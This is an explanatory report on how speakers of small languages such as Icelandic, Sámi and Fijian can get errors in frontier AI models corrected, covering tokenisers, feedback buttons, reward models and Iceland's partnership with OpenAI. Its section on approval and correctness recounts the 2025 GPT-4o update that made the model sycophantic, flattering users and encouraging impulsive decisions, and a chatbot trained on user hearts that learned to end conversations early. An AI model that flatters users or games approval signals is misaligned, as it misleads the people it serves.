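# How small language communities can correct frontier AI models

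## Why models make errors in small languages, and what a correction needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what is likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Frontier models are the most capable current general-purpose models, and companies offer them in a hundred languages or more. They rarely make mistakes in English, but in Fijian or South Sámi they make mistakes that a speaker would notice at once. The speaker usually has no obvious way to get them corrected.

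Much of the difference in how well models handle languages comes from how much text they had to train on. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech for training, though it may have many speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of 53 models by the language-services company RWS, gives each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a proxy for training data. English has 41 per cent and Fijian has 0.0001 per cent. Icelandic, with about 370,000 speakers, has 0.038 per cent. That is nearly four times the share of Tagalog, which has some 80 million speakers, but the internet in the Philippines is largely in English. A small language community is the speakers, learners and institutions of a language whose market is too small for AI companies to serve it unprompted. Such a language typically has little text as well.

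### How a model is made

Before any training, the developer chooses a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces called tokens from a fixed list. The list reflects which strings of letters recur most in a sample of text, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language barely present in the sample breaks into fragments. The usual measure of the cost is the tokenisation premium. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, calculates it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages:

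premium = tokens needed in the language ÷ tokens needed for the same text in English

Companies charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window). A premium of 2 therefore doubles the price and halves the amount of text that fits.

The number of tokens a small language needs depends heavily on its script. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that small languages written in Latin letters need relatively few tokens, while those in other scripts need many more. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English under the old tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Tamasheq, a Berber language, needed far fewer tokens once its text moved from the Tifinagh script to Latin letters, which creates an incentive that works against efforts to keep Tifinagh in use. Among newer tokenisers, Burkert and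 colleagues found that Tigrinya needed 3.4 times as many tokens per character as English with Google's, and at least ten times as many with those of Mistral and NVIDIA. It is harder to establish whether splitting words into more tokens also makes the answers worse. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites work by Lundin and colleagues on 16 African languages in which more tokens per word went with lower accuracy, but the languages split into the most tokens also tend to have little text, and a correlation cannot separate the two effects.

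Pretraining comes next, and it is by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers in the model) to make the right token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, vocabulary and facts. For most languages, nobody planned this learning. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, call it "incidental multilingualism", because the model learned from whatever text was on the web. Little of that text was in African languages, which together make up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large non-English web collection, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

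A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns it into an assistant. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This requires raters who can read the language. Burkert and colleagues credit only the top ten of the thirty languages in their test with dedicated work of this kind from every major frontier lab, and those ten do not include Icelandic or Basque.

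Finally, there is the product around the model. It includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company or an app developer places before the user's words. It often also includes a speech recogniser, safety filters and a language setting.

### Six kinds of error

Most ungrammatical output occurs because the pretraining data contained too few examples for the model to learn the grammatical pattern. *SAGA* (2026), a study of Nordic languages, gives the example of a model that wrote *við vorum að fá okkur kaffi og spjallaði* for "we were getting coffee and chatted". The last verb is singular, although its subject is "we".

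Models sometimes answer a prompt in a larger language related to the one it was written in. The best-documented case is an old one, reported in *Issues Surrounding the Use of ChatGPT in Similar Languages* (Nomoto 2023). In May 2023, Nomoto gave the free version of ChatGPT 100 prompts in Malay, and it answered 66 in Indonesian, 31 in Malay and three in a mixture. When asked to label the same prompts with a language code, ChatGPT correctly identified all 100 as Malay, so the error lay in its choice of language for the reply. Nomoto concluded that ChatGPT treated Malay as a non-standard variety of Indonesian, which had almost nine times as many words as Malay in GPT-3's training data.

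Later work on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, fits that diagnosis. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where a reply risked slipping into another language. A token from the wrong language ranked first at 57 per cent of those points, but a token from the right language was among the top three at 99 per cent. Because the model had the knowledge but often ranked a wrong-language token above it, a fairly light fix may correct this kind of error. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, for instance, advises developers to state the reply language in the system prompt. Nomoto fairly objects to such remedies on the grounds that Indonesian speakers never had to ask for their language. By spring 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues found that five frontier models mostly kept to the requested language in short replies. In longer writing, the models differed greatly only for the languages with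 the least data.

Translated-sounding phrasing is harder to catch, because every word may be correct. South Sámi expresses "I have red trousers" with a construction that literally means "Mine are red trousers". People also write *Manne åtnam rööpses måvhkah*, "I own red trousers", which copies the Norwegian or Swedish sentence piece by piece. Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, a group in Tromsø that builds Sámi language tools, give this example in *The Ethical Question* (2024). They worry that a model trained on the available text will learn the copy as the normal form. Current models also produce phrasing like this. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a native reader called one of GPT-5.5's answers in romanised Kannada "almost English".

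False cultural facts have a similar origin, since outsiders wrote much of what is on the web about small peoples. When asked in October 2023 where the South Sámi area is, ChatGPT placed it mainly in the northern parts of Norway and Sweden, then named Trøndelag, which is in central Norway. Wiechetek and colleagues objected more to the answer's omission of the reindeer-herding communities, the families, the dialects and the history with the two states. Fluent prose makes such failures harder to notice. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions, some about local culture, in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Accuracy was 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in the two smaller languages than in English, but the prose remained fluent.

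In products where a separate recogniser turns speech into text, errors can enter before the language model receives the text. In Māori, for example, *matua* means "father" and *mātua*, with a long first vowel, means "parents". A recogniser that loses vowel length can turn a question about someone's parents into one about their father, and even a good model will then answer the wrong question.

Safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting doubt, comes largely from fine-tuning and RLHF, which are mostly done in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training is rarely done in other languages, and then only in a few large ones. The effect can be subtle. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter account of research Anthropic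 published in July, reports that Claude tends to challenge a user's assumptions in English, but in Indonesian it carries out the request without flagging its own uncertainty. Indonesian has some 270 million speakers, so it would be surprising if Claude did better in a much smaller language such as Greenlandic.

### Common usage and the community's standard

Errors are judged against a standard, and for a small language that standard may differ from the most common usage online. Pretraining relies on good sentences outnumbering bad ones in a large enough collection of text. This holds for English, but Wiechetek and colleagues argue that it fails for Sámi. South Sámi has perhaps 300 to 500 speakers and a text collection of about two million words, and most of the writers learned the language at school in a few hours a week. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a survey that found spelling errors in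 9 per cent of South Sámi words, or roughly two per sentence, against 0.65 per cent in Icelandic. Only 7 of 45 Wikipedia editions in Indigenous languages of the far north had native speakers among their authors, and machine-translated Wikipedia pages make the problem worse.

More text containing the same wrong forms would not help, because the model would assign those forms a higher probability. The model also cannot infer a ruling that few people have followed yet, such as the South Sámi language council's decision on how to express negation. When people publish the model's output, the next model trains on its errors.

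Burkert and colleagues find a similar pattern well beyond Sámi. They had linguists write sentences containing errors that models tend to miss, many of which native speakers also make. In one Fijian sentence, "We ate the fish that was caught in the morning", the verb is *kana*, "eat", where the grammar requires *kania*, "eat something"; three of five models judged it correct. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model averaged 0.36 across all thirty languages. These items were deliberately the hardest, and a sample of the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary errors, so models can often recognise bad grammar. The results suggest that models learn how people write, including the habits that a language council is trying to discourage.

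Correcting a model also requires somebody to decide what the standard is. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out of their test because it has two competing standards, two scripts and no single authority. A form that one speaker reports as a mistake may be correct in another's dialect, or may reflect a change that younger speakers have already made. Wiechetek and colleagues want the community and its language experts to settle such cases. That seems right, but it leaves open who speaks for the community.

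### How large the gap is in 2026

The size of the gap between English and small languages depends heavily on what is measured. On tests of knowledge, it has nearly closed for the best models. Anthropic publishes scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as a percentage of each model's English result. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5 per cent in Yoruba, the lowest-scoring language on the list, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0. In an earlier version of the table, Opus 4 reached 78.9 per cent and Haiku 3.5 reached 46.1. The two tables use different test sets, so the size of the rise is inexact, but it is far too large for the change of test set to explain. In *DeepSEA* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 99.2 in mathematics in English and 96.4 in low-resource Southeast Asian languages. Its score for answering questions about a passage falls further, from 87.9 to 81.7.

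*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared six versions of open models and found that scores on a translated mathematics exam correlated almost perfectly with scores on an English one, but not at all with users' ratings of the models. The models reasoned in English whatever the language of the question. A near-perfect Yoruba score therefore shows that the model understood the question and knew the answer, but it is weak evidence of how well the model uses Yoruba. Yoruba also has tens of millions of speakers, and Anthropic's table includes no language of a small community.

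Results from translation tests are less encouraging. Burkert and colleagues had each model translate English sentences into a language and back, then scored from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived. Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The scores correlated strongly with a language's share of the web (0.86 on a logarithmic scale). Maltese was an exception, scoring 0.74 with a web share of only 0.003 per cent. The researchers credit its status as an official EU language, which brings carefully translated text and institutional backing. If they are right, a modest amount of good material can help a small language as much as a large amount of web text helps other languages.

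The low-resource average also rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the oldest and newest models in the test, and the best reached about 0.74. The newest models date from June 2026, so the gap is probably smaller by now. But it may also be larger than it looks, because "I own red trousers" would keep its meaning when translated back into English and earn full marks.

### The four steps of a correction

A feedback channel is any route by which a reported error can lead to a change in a model's behaviour. For any channel to work, someone must notice the error, the report must reach someone who can act on it, the model must change, and the community must be able to verify the change.

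Errors often go uncorrected because nobody notices them. The model gives no warning. Mukherjee and colleagues told models that they could decline a task, but on most tasks the models still attempted more than 94 per cent of requests, many of them badly. Most developers do not speak the language, and speakers of the larger neighbouring language, such as Indonesian users of ChatGPT, never see the problem. Using another model as the judge is a poor substitute for asking a native speaker. *The Invisible Gap* records an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash that an AI judge scored at 10.4 out of 12 and a native reader at 3. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, AI judges gave similar scores to models that three native speakers rated very differently.

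Who can correct a model depends on whether it is closed or open-weight. Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the owner's product or interface, and only the owner can alter their parameters. A complaint on social media changes nothing unless someone at the company acts on it. Iceland's government went directly to OpenAI over GPT-4, an option that few communities have. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a university department or the community itself may be able to correct it. The drawback is a worse starting point. In tests by Skorobogat and colleagues, leading open models scored above 88 on sequences of well-resourced languages and below 50 on sequences of low-resource ones. A score of 80 is the usual threshold for a usable translation.

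The change can happen at any of the stages described above, and the stage determines how long it lasts. An instruction in the prompt works immediately but lasts only for that conversation. Fine-tuning alters the parameters of one model. Better web text reaches only models that a developer has yet to train, and only if the developer collects it. Any of these changes can be undone by a regression, a fault that appears or returns when the developer updates the model.

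Verifying a correction is the step that outsiders most easily get wrong. Asking the model which languages it supports doesn't help. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked Llama 4 Maverick this in 20 different wordings, its list ranged from one language to 183. Getting a good sentence on a single retry is also weak evidence that the correction worked, because results vary even when the model hasn't changed. Burkert and colleagues ran their grammar test three times on each model at its normal settings, and the best and worst runs within a single language typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy. Verification needs a benchmark, a fixed set of test items like the one that now exists for North Sámi grammar, run several times before the change and several times after.

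## Ratings and error reports inside closed products

For most speakers, the easiest way to give feedback is the thumbs-down button under an answer. An Icelander who sees a wrong case ending in ChatGPT can click that button immediately. Companies publish little about whether and how they use these ratings, but enough is public to trace the main stages a rating goes through and to estimate how much ratings in a small language affect the model.

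### From a click to an update

Rating a response also gives the company the conversation around it. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT users, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Under a similar policy for Claude, described in *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity and may train on it. If a teacher pastes in an unpublished story and rates the translation, the company may therefore train on the story too.

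*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of what can happen to ratings after users give them. It describes how Meta used the heart reactions that people leave on answers from its chatbot, Meta AI. Only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The researchers collected a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. They chose the examples so that a tenth of the answers had hearts, then trained a reward model on them to predict how likely an answer was to receive one.

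They then used that reward model to train the language model. For each prompt the language model wrote four answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Scores for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgements, carried more weight than the hearts. The researchers then tested each new version on at least a million prompts from live users. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version trained without them.

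### What the training averages over

Some products collect the paired comparisons used in RLHF directly from their users. Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Gemini, occasionally shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, according to Google documentation copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026). The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted preference:

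P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If a leads by 2, it is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss as small as possible:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

The sum runs over all N comparisons, so each one contributes 1/N of the total, whoever made it and in whatever language.

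A thumbs-down rates one answer, with no second answer to compare it with. The reward model therefore has to learn by predicting a yes or a no, as Meta's did from hearts, and the loss is again an average over every rating. To measure how much accuracy this sacrifices, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired preferences and removed one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining single answers was only 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. The gap was larger with less data and became marginal only above 100,000 examples, far more than a small language community is likely to supply.

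Suppose a product has a billion users, of whom 350,000 (0.035 per cent) speak a language about the size of Icelandic. If they rate answers as often as everyone else, about 350 of every million ratings will be theirs. Many of them will use the product in English much of the time, and if one in five of their ratings is for an answer in their own language, that leaves about 70 per million in that language. For South Sámi, with at most 500 speakers, the same assumptions give at most one rating in every ten million.

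A reward model takes the text it scores as input, so it can in principle learn that Icelandic answers need different case endings without changing its scores for English. But 70 Icelandic ratings give it very little training signal for this. It will mostly apply to Icelandic what it learned from the other 999,930 ratings, such as giving higher scores for clear layout or a friendly tone. Some of the 70 will also be about a wrong fact or an unwanted refusal, and a thumbs-down alone does not distinguish these from bad grammar.

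A developer could give the ratings in one language more weight. To make those 70 count for 1 per cent of the loss, each would need a weight of about 144:

(70 × 144) ÷ (70 × 144 + 999,930) ≈ 0.01

Seventy ratings weighted to have the influence of about 10,000 would still be only as reliable as 70. If 60 per cent of them were negative, the true rate among speakers could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 71 per cent, compared with about 59 to 61 per cent for 10,000 real ratings. One enthusiast who supplied seven of the 70 would have as much influence as a thousand other ratings, even though speakers don't always agree on what is correct.

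Heavy weighting also adds noise to what the reward model learns from all languages. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. With a weight of 144, it falls from a million to about 415,000. A weight of 14, which would raise the language's share to 0.1 per cent, leaves it at about 988,000. Moderate weighting therefore adds little noise for other languages, and a company with a hundred million ratings would have 7,000 in the language, enough to be worth weighting. With fewer, it would do better to recruit raters who know the language, as OpenAI did with Icelandic volunteers.

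### Approval is not correctness

User ratings can help to change a model's behaviour significantly, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT models train on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them, and that the balance between these signals affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

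The episode is good evidence that ratings can influence a frontier model, though it is hard to say how much of the change came from them. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the subject, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of the ordinary ways the company teaches its models how to behave.

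Users give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, which may have little to do with whether the answers are right. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It had learned that people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. So the version of the chatbot trained hardest on hearts started ending conversations too early, and the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent.

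People who rate answers in a small language may not be able to judge them. A learner of South Sámi who writes "I own red trousers" in the Norwegian way will see nothing wrong when the model does the same, and may well rate a friendly answer containing the phrase highly. If enough learners do this, the ratings will reinforce the error.

OpenAI's checks before the launch also missed the sycophancy, which none of its tests had been designed to measure. The standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of these favourable results. A drop in the quality of a model's Greenlandic could pass the checks in the same way, and there would be far fewer users to complain afterwards.

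### How downvotes could drive a language out

Speakers who downvote every bad answer in their language could in theory end up with fewer answers in it. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of the rated answers in English but only 40 per cent of those in Greenlandic, because the Greenlandic is poor. A reward model trained on these separate ratings may learn to give Greenlandic text a low score in general. During further training, the language model answers a Greenlandic question once in Greenlandic and once in English. If the reward model scores the answers by language alone, the English one gets 0.8 and the Greenlandic one 0.4. Training then makes English replies to Greenlandic questions more likely.

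This depends on the reward model having seen few ratings of English replies to Greenlandic questions. If speakers downvote those replies too, it can learn that they are unwelcome, but at 70 ratings per million or fewer it will have little chance to. Comparing two answers in the same language avoids the difficulty. If the reward model takes a penalty c off everything in Greenlandic, the penalty cancels out:

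(r(a) − c) − (r(b) − c) = r(a) − r(b)

Such a comparison can therefore teach the model which Greenlandic is better without also teaching it to avoid Greenlandic.

This is a prediction from how the training works, not something a developer has reported, but Han and colleagues saw a close parallel. People seldom leave a heart on a refusal, so the reward model gave refusals low scores even when refusing was right. Filtering the data hardly helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. A developer could protect small languages in the same way, by rewarding replies in the language of the question.

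Training can also affect behaviour well beyond what the developer meant to change. In 2026 OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to its work on one optional "Nerdy" personality, according to the newspaper Eastern Eye. User ratings didn't cause this, but the case makes it more plausible that a penalty learned from bad Greenlandic could also affect good Greenlandic.

### Ten years of volunteer corrections at Google Translate

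A thumbs-down does not supply the right answer, however many people click it. Google Translate's Contribute feature, which ran from 2014 to March 2024, let users supply one. At the start, according to eWeek's *Google Asks Language Lovers to Help Refine Translate Services*, a user who saw a bad translation could click a pencil icon, type a better one and submit it. Volunteers could also rate existing translations, supply new ones and help prepare languages that Google had not yet added. Google said it planned to use the corrections to "learn your language a little better".

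Google switched off Translate's Contribute feature in March 2024. Its notice said that speakers had often provided helpful suggestions when Contribute first launched, but that Translate had since improved so much that the company would go on without them (Google, 2024). Slator's language-industry report *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* adds that Google credited the volunteers with helping it to introduce new languages.

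Some of those volunteers were unhappy. One who had worked on Fulfulde, a West African language with some 37 million speakers, told Google that contributions in the language had reached 52,600 by 23 March, and asked whether the effort had been wasted. The question was reasonable, because Translate's overall improvement was little evidence that its Fulfulde translations had improved. In its notice, Google gave no figures for individual languages and did not say what would happen to the contributions it already had.

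According to Slator, users were left with a choice between "good" and "poor" and a list of possible reasons for a poor rating. A Fulfulde speaker could still tell Google that a translation was bad, but could no longer include a better one with the rating.

Adam Bittlingmayer, a former Google Translate engineer, told Slator that machine translation as a field had failed to use human feedback, and that the best feedback is incidental, produced as everyone uses a product. He may be right about large languages, but small languages have few users and so produce little incidental feedback. Contribute depended on how much work volunteers were willing to do, and a few determined people could supply thousands of corrections. A few careless or malicious people could do the same, so a feature of this kind needs someone to check the submissions.

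### What users can send in late 2026

Gemini comes closest to what Contribute offered, because a user who clicks "Bad response" can choose a reason and then write a comment, which can include the correct form. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* says that trained teams review the feedback but does not specify which languages they read. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, detached from the user's account. People with school accounts cannot add a comment, so a teacher at a Māori-language school can tell Google that an answer was bad but would need a private account to explain why.

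OpenAI has a similar button in ChatGPT, with a menu of issues that includes a category for safety and legal concerns. It also has an open web form for examples of answers that fell short, and its terms let the company use these examples for training and evaluations. The evaluations may be more useful to a small language, because a training example is one among millions, while a test question can reveal the same mistake in every later version of the model if OpenAI includes it.

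Claude has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons too, and Anthropic applies much the same storage rules to organisations as to private users. An organisation's owner can turn the buttons off for everyone in it. On OpenAI's developer platform, the thumbs-down button appears only if the organisation has enabled feedback. A language institute that relies on its staff to report errors should check these settings first.

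In chats with businesses that use Meta's AI, customers can type "/feedback" and comment on the accuracy of an answer, according to Meta (2025). Meta AI itself has forms for reporting a source or link used in an answer. These forms could help with a false claim about Sámi history taken from a bad web page, but they are not much use for a wrong verb ending. Meta's *Announcing the Language Technology Partner Program* (2025) invites organisations, rather than individuals who notice a mistake, to work with the company on underserved languages.

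None of these help pages promises a reply. Anthropic removes the user's identity before it uses the feedback, and Google detaches reviewed feedback from the account. This protects people's privacy but makes it difficult to tell them later that their correction has been adopted. People who write on the companies' forums do sometimes get an answer, usually about where else to write. When ethan.647297 complained on a Meta forum that Llama 4's replies were too short, he or she was told to use the app's feedback function, and the thread was closed. In 2026 Toddd, a newcomer to OpenAI's forum, could not find a form for reporting images that a filter had wrongly blocked. The reply, in *Just trying to help report errors*, recommended the support chat or an email and acknowledged that the process was "more confusing than it should be".

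*Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, points out that such buttons give people an active part in a model's development, whereas before they contributed only through the text that companies collected. Their part is limited because the company designs the questions and decides what to do with the answers. A speaker who sends a correction cannot tell whether anyone read it, and can find out whether it worked only by testing the model again.

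### Structured reports from outsiders

People who find security holes in software have a better system. They fill in a form with the details an engineer needs, and a team at the company assesses each report. Several researchers want to extend this to every kind of fault in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting schemes and found them inconsistent and hard to discover. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53. Even experienced AI researchers were often unaware of the schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic run. Most of the developers' schemes in the survey accept only security vulnerabilities, and one of OpenAI's covers safety incidents, but neither category includes language errors such as a wrong plural in Icelandic.

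Their alternative, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form for reporting any flaw. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can send to several developers at once. It can also record details that developers said they need but seldom get, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through the website or through another company's product, where an error in Icelandic may well look different.

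Being able to send one report to many companies would help small language communities. Frontier models learn from much the same web text, so they probably share many mistakes, and a community with a handful of volunteers cannot spend its time filling in a separate form for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

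At its launch in July 2026, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and its designers had not yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed faster. They had consulted 49 experts, mostly from North American and European organisations. The form's categories of flaw come largely from lists of security problems. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Someone reporting a wrong verb form would normally answer no to all three. The form would still accept the report, but a busy engineer would have little reason to read it first.

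Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, raised a related worry in a July 2026 press report reposted by traeai. She said that a scheme open to everyone may be flooded with reports, many of them minor, and that it needs the backing of trusted organisations. The same report describes a bill in the US Congress that would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and run a central database. Developers would still need a reason to act on the reports.

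A language community can improve its chances of getting errors fixed by sending related ones in batches. A batch of fifty or a hundred would be much more useful to a developer than the same number of separate complaints. Each entry should give the prompt, the model's answer, the corrected answer, the dialect, the rule behind the correction, the model version and how often repeating the prompt reproduced the error. An engineer who cannot read the language could then run the whole batch as a test. If a language council or university department endorsed the batch, the engineer would also have some reason to trust the corrected answers.

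## Agreements between language communities and AI companies

A company that agrees to work with a language community can train on the community's texts, change the company's tokeniser and run the community's tests on each new model, as well as read its error reports. Iceland's work with OpenAI is the fullest public example, though most of the information about it comes from the partners. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, a promotional case study, and *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), a paper by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. The ministry wrote it with Miðeind, the Icelandic software company that worked with OpenAI, and Almannarómur, the non-profit that managed the state's language programme.

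### The state programme and the 2022 delegation

Iceland had been collecting language data for years before it approached OpenAI. In 2014 its parliament voted unanimously to address the position of Icelandic in the digital age. In 2017 the government published a plan for a language technology programme, which it completed in 2023. A consortium of universities, companies and public institutions built large text collections, a grammar checker, synthetic voices, a speech recogniser and a translation engine. The state paid the full cost of the core projects and refunded half the cost of developing products that used them. A public campaign, with the president as its patron, collected thousands of hours of speech through a website.

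None of this put Icelandic into the products people used. In May 2022 the president and the minister of culture led a delegation to the United States to show technology companies the data and offer help using it. The most successful meeting led to the collaboration between Miðeind and OpenAI. Icelanders also gave presentations to Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. According to the ministry's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), the results were mixed, and some products still lacked Icelandic.

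### Forty volunteers and four answers

Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive, assembled 40 volunteers to teach GPT-4 better Icelandic through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A volunteer gave the model a prompt, and it wrote four answers. The volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer, and OpenAI used the results for further training.

This yields far more information than a thumbs-down. Suppose the volunteer picks answer B from A, B, C and D, then edits it into B*. The choice ranks B above three other answers, and the edit ranks B* above all four:

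3 + 4 = 7 comparisons from one prompt

B* is also a correct answer that the model can learn to imitate by ordinary fine-tuning. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say which of these uses it made of the edited answers.

Þorsteinsson's team had earlier fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. OpenAI claims that RLHF gives results with just 100 examples, which would make it usable for languages with much less data. But the RLHF work used GPT-4, which was already much better at Icelandic than its predecessors. Þorsteinsson attributes the earlier failure to GPT-3, saying the ability to write correct Icelandic "just wasn't there". A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model, but OpenAI's case study doesn't do this, nor does it report scores from before and after the 100 examples.

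The claim could still be true of Icelandic. A hundred edited answers may be enough to make a model use forms it has already learned but ranks too low. They cannot teach it thousands of forms that hardly appeared in its pretraining data, so a community whose language was nearly absent from that data should not expect the same result.

GPT-4 still made errors after the first round. In an answer about babies sleeping outdoors, it wrote *fersk hrein vindur*, "fresh clean wind", with feminine adjectives before a masculine noun. OpenAI published a corrected version beside it, but even in this showcase example, the correction needed checking. It fixes those adjectives but leaves *nægur klætt*, "enough dressed", which uses an adjective where Icelandic needs an adverb.

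### Four billion words and a larger vocabulary

The partners then moved to an earlier stage of training. According to the ministry, by September 2024 Iceland had given OpenAI access to over 4 billion words of good Icelandic text, along with benchmarks. OpenAI used the text in GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and in every later model up to the time of the paper. OpenAI confirmed that it had used Icelandic data when it launched its Data Partnerships programme on 9 November 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), writing that it had worked with Iceland to improve GPT-4 by "integrating their curated datasets". Neither side has published a test that isolates the data's effect.

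Miðeind's benchmarks let OpenAI's developers compare versions of a model in a language they could not read. The ministry reports that the results guided the developers' work and helped establish how much text, and what kind, is needed for a small language.

Miðeind's experiments also revealed problems with the tokeniser, which handled rare letters poorly and split Icelandic words into too many pieces. OpenAI could correct this only by training a new model. The ministry credits the exchange with helping to improve multilingual support in later models, especially GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. Shorter sequences save more than the price per token suggests, because part of a typical model's computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Cutting the number of tokens by a third reduces that part by more than half:

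(2/3)² ≈ 0.44

Miðeind could plausibly have influenced the new vocabulary, but OpenAI had other reasons to adopt it. The ministry's examples of badly served languages include Japanese and Hindi, which have far more speakers and potential customers than Icelandic.

### How much better the Icelandic became

Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* provides the independent numbers that the partners' accounts lack, although Miðeind is itself a partner, so its tests may not be fully independent. Four of its six tests, all scored out of 100, are the most useful here. In the first, the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, and in the second it judges whether a sentence contains a grammatical error. Guessing would score about 50 on either. In the third, the model gives inflected forms of adjectives and nouns. In the fourth, it answers questions about Icelandic culture and history,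 with half marks for a partly correct answer.

| Model | Filling a gap | Spotting errors | Inflection | Icelandic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.0 | 52.0 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.8 | 60.5 | 76.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 68.0 | 87.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 71.5 | 95.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 72.5 | 88.8 | 45.2 |
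| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8 | 71.5 | 90.8 | 52.7 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly on the inflection test, which covers 300 pairs of words in four cases, singular and plural, for a total of 2,400 forms. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 939 of them right and GPT-5 got 2,285. GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4 Turbo at inflection but no better at filling gaps. This is consistent with the new vocabulary having helped, but so much else changed between the two models that it's impossible to tell from the scores.

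The Claude scores give reason to doubt that the agreement explains most of the rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out within weeks of GPT-4o and beat it on all six of Miðeind's tests, though Iceland's accounts of these years describe no comparable collaboration with Anthropic. The earlier Claude 2.1 had scored close to chance on two of them. Larger models and better training evidently improved Claude's Icelandic a great deal without volunteers from Reykjavík. Iceland may still have contributed, because its text collections were open and Anthropic could also have trained on them. In that case, publishing the data did more for the language than the agreement with one company.

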